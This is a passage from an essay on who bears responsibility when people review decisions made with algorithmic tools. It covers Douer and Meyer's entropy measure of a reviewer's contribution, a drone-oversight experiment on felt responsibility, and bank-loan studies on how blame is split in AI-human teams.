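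Both arguments conflict with Susienka's claim that someone must bear the moral weight of a grave decision about another person. She thinks a doctor's lasting discomfort is part of what the patient is owed, while Danaher sees it as a burden to be removed. Both views count against the arrangement most organisations use, in which a reviewer signs for choices she didn't control. The reviewer carries the burden without giving the family the attention Susienka wants to protect.

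### Measuring the reviewer's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on how much a person contributes to a decision. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ask how uncertain the person's choice remains once one knows the tool's output. They measure uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. If X is the person's choice and Y the tool's output, then

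responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the choice before the tool's output is known, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains afterwards. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is 0 if the output determines the choice and 1 if the two are independent.

Suppose a tool recommends "demand" and "drop" equally often, and a reviewer agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, whichever it recommends. She then also chooses each option half the time, so H(X) is 1. Once the recommendation is known, her choice follows it with probability 0.8 and departs from it with probability 0.2, which gives

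H(X|Y) = −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72

Her score is 0.72. If she agreed 95 per cent of the time, it would be 0.29, and at 99 per cent it would be 0.08. So a reviewer who almost always agrees contributes very little of her own, even though she signs every decision.

For the benefits office, the calculation has to cover all 20,000 households, because the tool's main contribution is choosing which 300 files anyone opens. The careless office sends letters to all 300 households on the list and to no others, so it scores 0. The well-meaning, careful office sends 130 letters and scores about 0.26. Its reviewers read every file on the list and reject more than half of the demands, but the tool has already excluded the other 19,700 households. The careful office with the revenue target sends 180 letters and scores about 0.20. The measure separates careful offices from careless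 ones, but it doesn't reflect the bad purpose of the office with the revenue target.

The ratio also does not measure moral responsibility. A reviewer who ignores both the file and the tool and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum, though she deserves serious blame. A reviewer who reverses every recommendation out of spite scores 0, because the tool's output perfectly predicts her choices. The ratio can also mislead as a measure of cause and effect. Suppose a reviewer never sees the tool's output, and she and the tool are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in 82 per cent of cases, and she will score 0.68, although the tool had no influence on her.

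Douer and Meyer can defend the last result because they define the measure as the person's unique contribution. If two good judges usually agree, the second adds little to what the first supplied. The score therefore measures how much the person's involvement changes the results, which is worth knowing before an organisation claims that human review protects anyone. It doesn't measure whether the changes are improvements.

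In two laboratory experiments, people classified items with help from tools of varying quality. The experiments compared three values for how much a person contributed. The theoretical value is the share a perfectly rational person would contribute, given how good the person and the tool are. Such a person would need less evidence to report a problem when the tool had raised an alarm than when it was silent. The measured value comes from what participants did, and the subjective value from how they rated their own contribution. The theoretical value correlated strongly with both others, so people had a reasonable sense of how much they were adding, at least in a simple task with a clear right answer.

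The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a very good tool. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was best for their results. A higher responsibility score can therefore be a sign of poorer decisions, as overrides were among the judges who did worse than the algorithm.

This is a serious difficulty for the view that a person must be able to overturn each decision. As tools improve, a sensible reviewer will agree with them more often, and her contribution to the outcomes will fall towards zero however conscientious she is. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human into the loop does not ensure that the human contributes meaningfully. People who would set the goal and let the better procedure decide will see this as a reason to take the reviewer off routine cases. But a reviewer's power to refuse, like an emergency brake, may matter most in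 a case too rare to affect an average.

### What overseers feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when software restricts their choices. Their 274 participants each watched ten videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Every flight ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what to do. The screen listed six actions. Depending on the participant's group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to consider when they rated their responsibility.

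People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who felt equally responsible. The single-action group also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. They decided faster and more accurately than the others, as expected, since their only available action was the correct one. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy.

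Felt responsibility therefore did not follow the participants' share of control. If people picked at random from the available actions, and used all six equally often over many flights, Douer and Meyer's measure would give 1 for six actions, 0.77 for four, 0.39 for two and 0 for one. Participants seem to have responded to whether they had a choice at all. A designer could use this to remove hopeless options without making people feel uninvolved, but could also misuse it by adding a second option that no sensible person would choose. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and agree with earlier work that they should not count as oversight under the AI Act.

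Participants in every group could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. A reviewer's power to refuse can be just as useless if, when she declines to confirm a demand, the office sends the file to a colleague with a shorter queue.

The single-action group's lower ratings of their own responsibility were fairly accurate, since they had little control over the crash. An employer might try to make them feel more responsible, but that would only add guilt without giving them any power. Although they felt less responsible than the other groups did, they rated the developer's responsibility no differently. Anyone who wants designers to answer for automated decisions can't count on users to shift the blame to the designers.

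The participants were not drone operators, no real drone crashed, and Faas and colleagues did not ask about the organisation that had put the drone into service. The result is also a problem for those who want the better procedure to decide and a person to approve its decisions, because the most accurate arrangement was the one in which the human felt least responsible and had least reason to. An office that wants that accuracy should probably stop asking anyone to approve individual cases and name the person who is accountable for the system.

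### Whom people blame

In four studies with about 1,800 people, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member was an AI system than when it was a human colleague. Since many people distrust AI, observers might be expected to blame the machine, and those involved to blame it even more readily. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. The team made a mistake, and nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility with a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that all of it belonged to the employee. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else.

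| Who judged, and what went wrong | Employee's share with an AI teammate | Employee's share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Self, discrimination (first study) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Self, unaffordable loans | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Self, discrimination (fourth study) | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Observer, falsified finances | about 65 | 51.4 |
| Observer, filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Observer, discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |

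The employee's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI. This was true for a trivial filing error as well as for serious harm, and when people judged themselves as well as others. People still gave themselves less than half of the responsibility when they worked with a human colleague, and in the first study they did so with the AI too. Working with an AI seems to have reduced the usual temptation to blame a colleague.

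Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see an AI as having little autonomy, so they look for someone who could have acted differently. In the second study, participants rated the employee as much more autonomous than the AI, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But they gave those ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgement they had already made. The researchers also tested whether people blamed themselves because AI threatened their sense of worth, and found no evidence of this. Differences in how much of a mind people saw in the AI did not explain the effect either.

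These experiments supply some of the evidence that the idea of a moral crumple zone lacked, but they don't show that people blame the human too much. The stories left out how much control the employee had, which leaves no correct answer to compare the ratings with. The slider also had only two options, so participants could not assign anything to the manager who had paired the employee with the software or to the company that sold it. A third option might have changed the result considerably. Participants were also only imagining a mistake at a bank, which is much easier than admitting to one when a job depends on it. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, though the effect appeared in all four studies.

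Together with the drone experiment, the results suggest that reviewers may feel little responsibility when software leaves them no real choice, while onlookers who know only that a person worked with an AI may blame the person. The two experiments used different tasks and questions, so nobody has yet shown both reactions to the same event. Researchers could test for both by showing observers the drone footage, telling some of them how many buttons the overseer had, and comparing their ratings with the overseer's own.

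If observers ignore how little choice a reviewer had, requiring a person to approve each decision can create a moral crumple zone even when the organisation is not trying to launder its agency. The finding that people still see the human as the one who could have chosen otherwise offers some encouragement to those who think people must choose the ends. But the human in the bank stories was the employee processing the loans, and whoever had decided what the lending was for had no role in them.

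An inquiry into a wrong letter can correct for this by establishing the reviewer's circumstances before it considers her conduct. It should find out what her screen showed, how long she had, what happened the last time she refused, and who set her target. Until it knows these things, it cannot tell whether the person who feels guilty, or the person everyone blames, is responsible.
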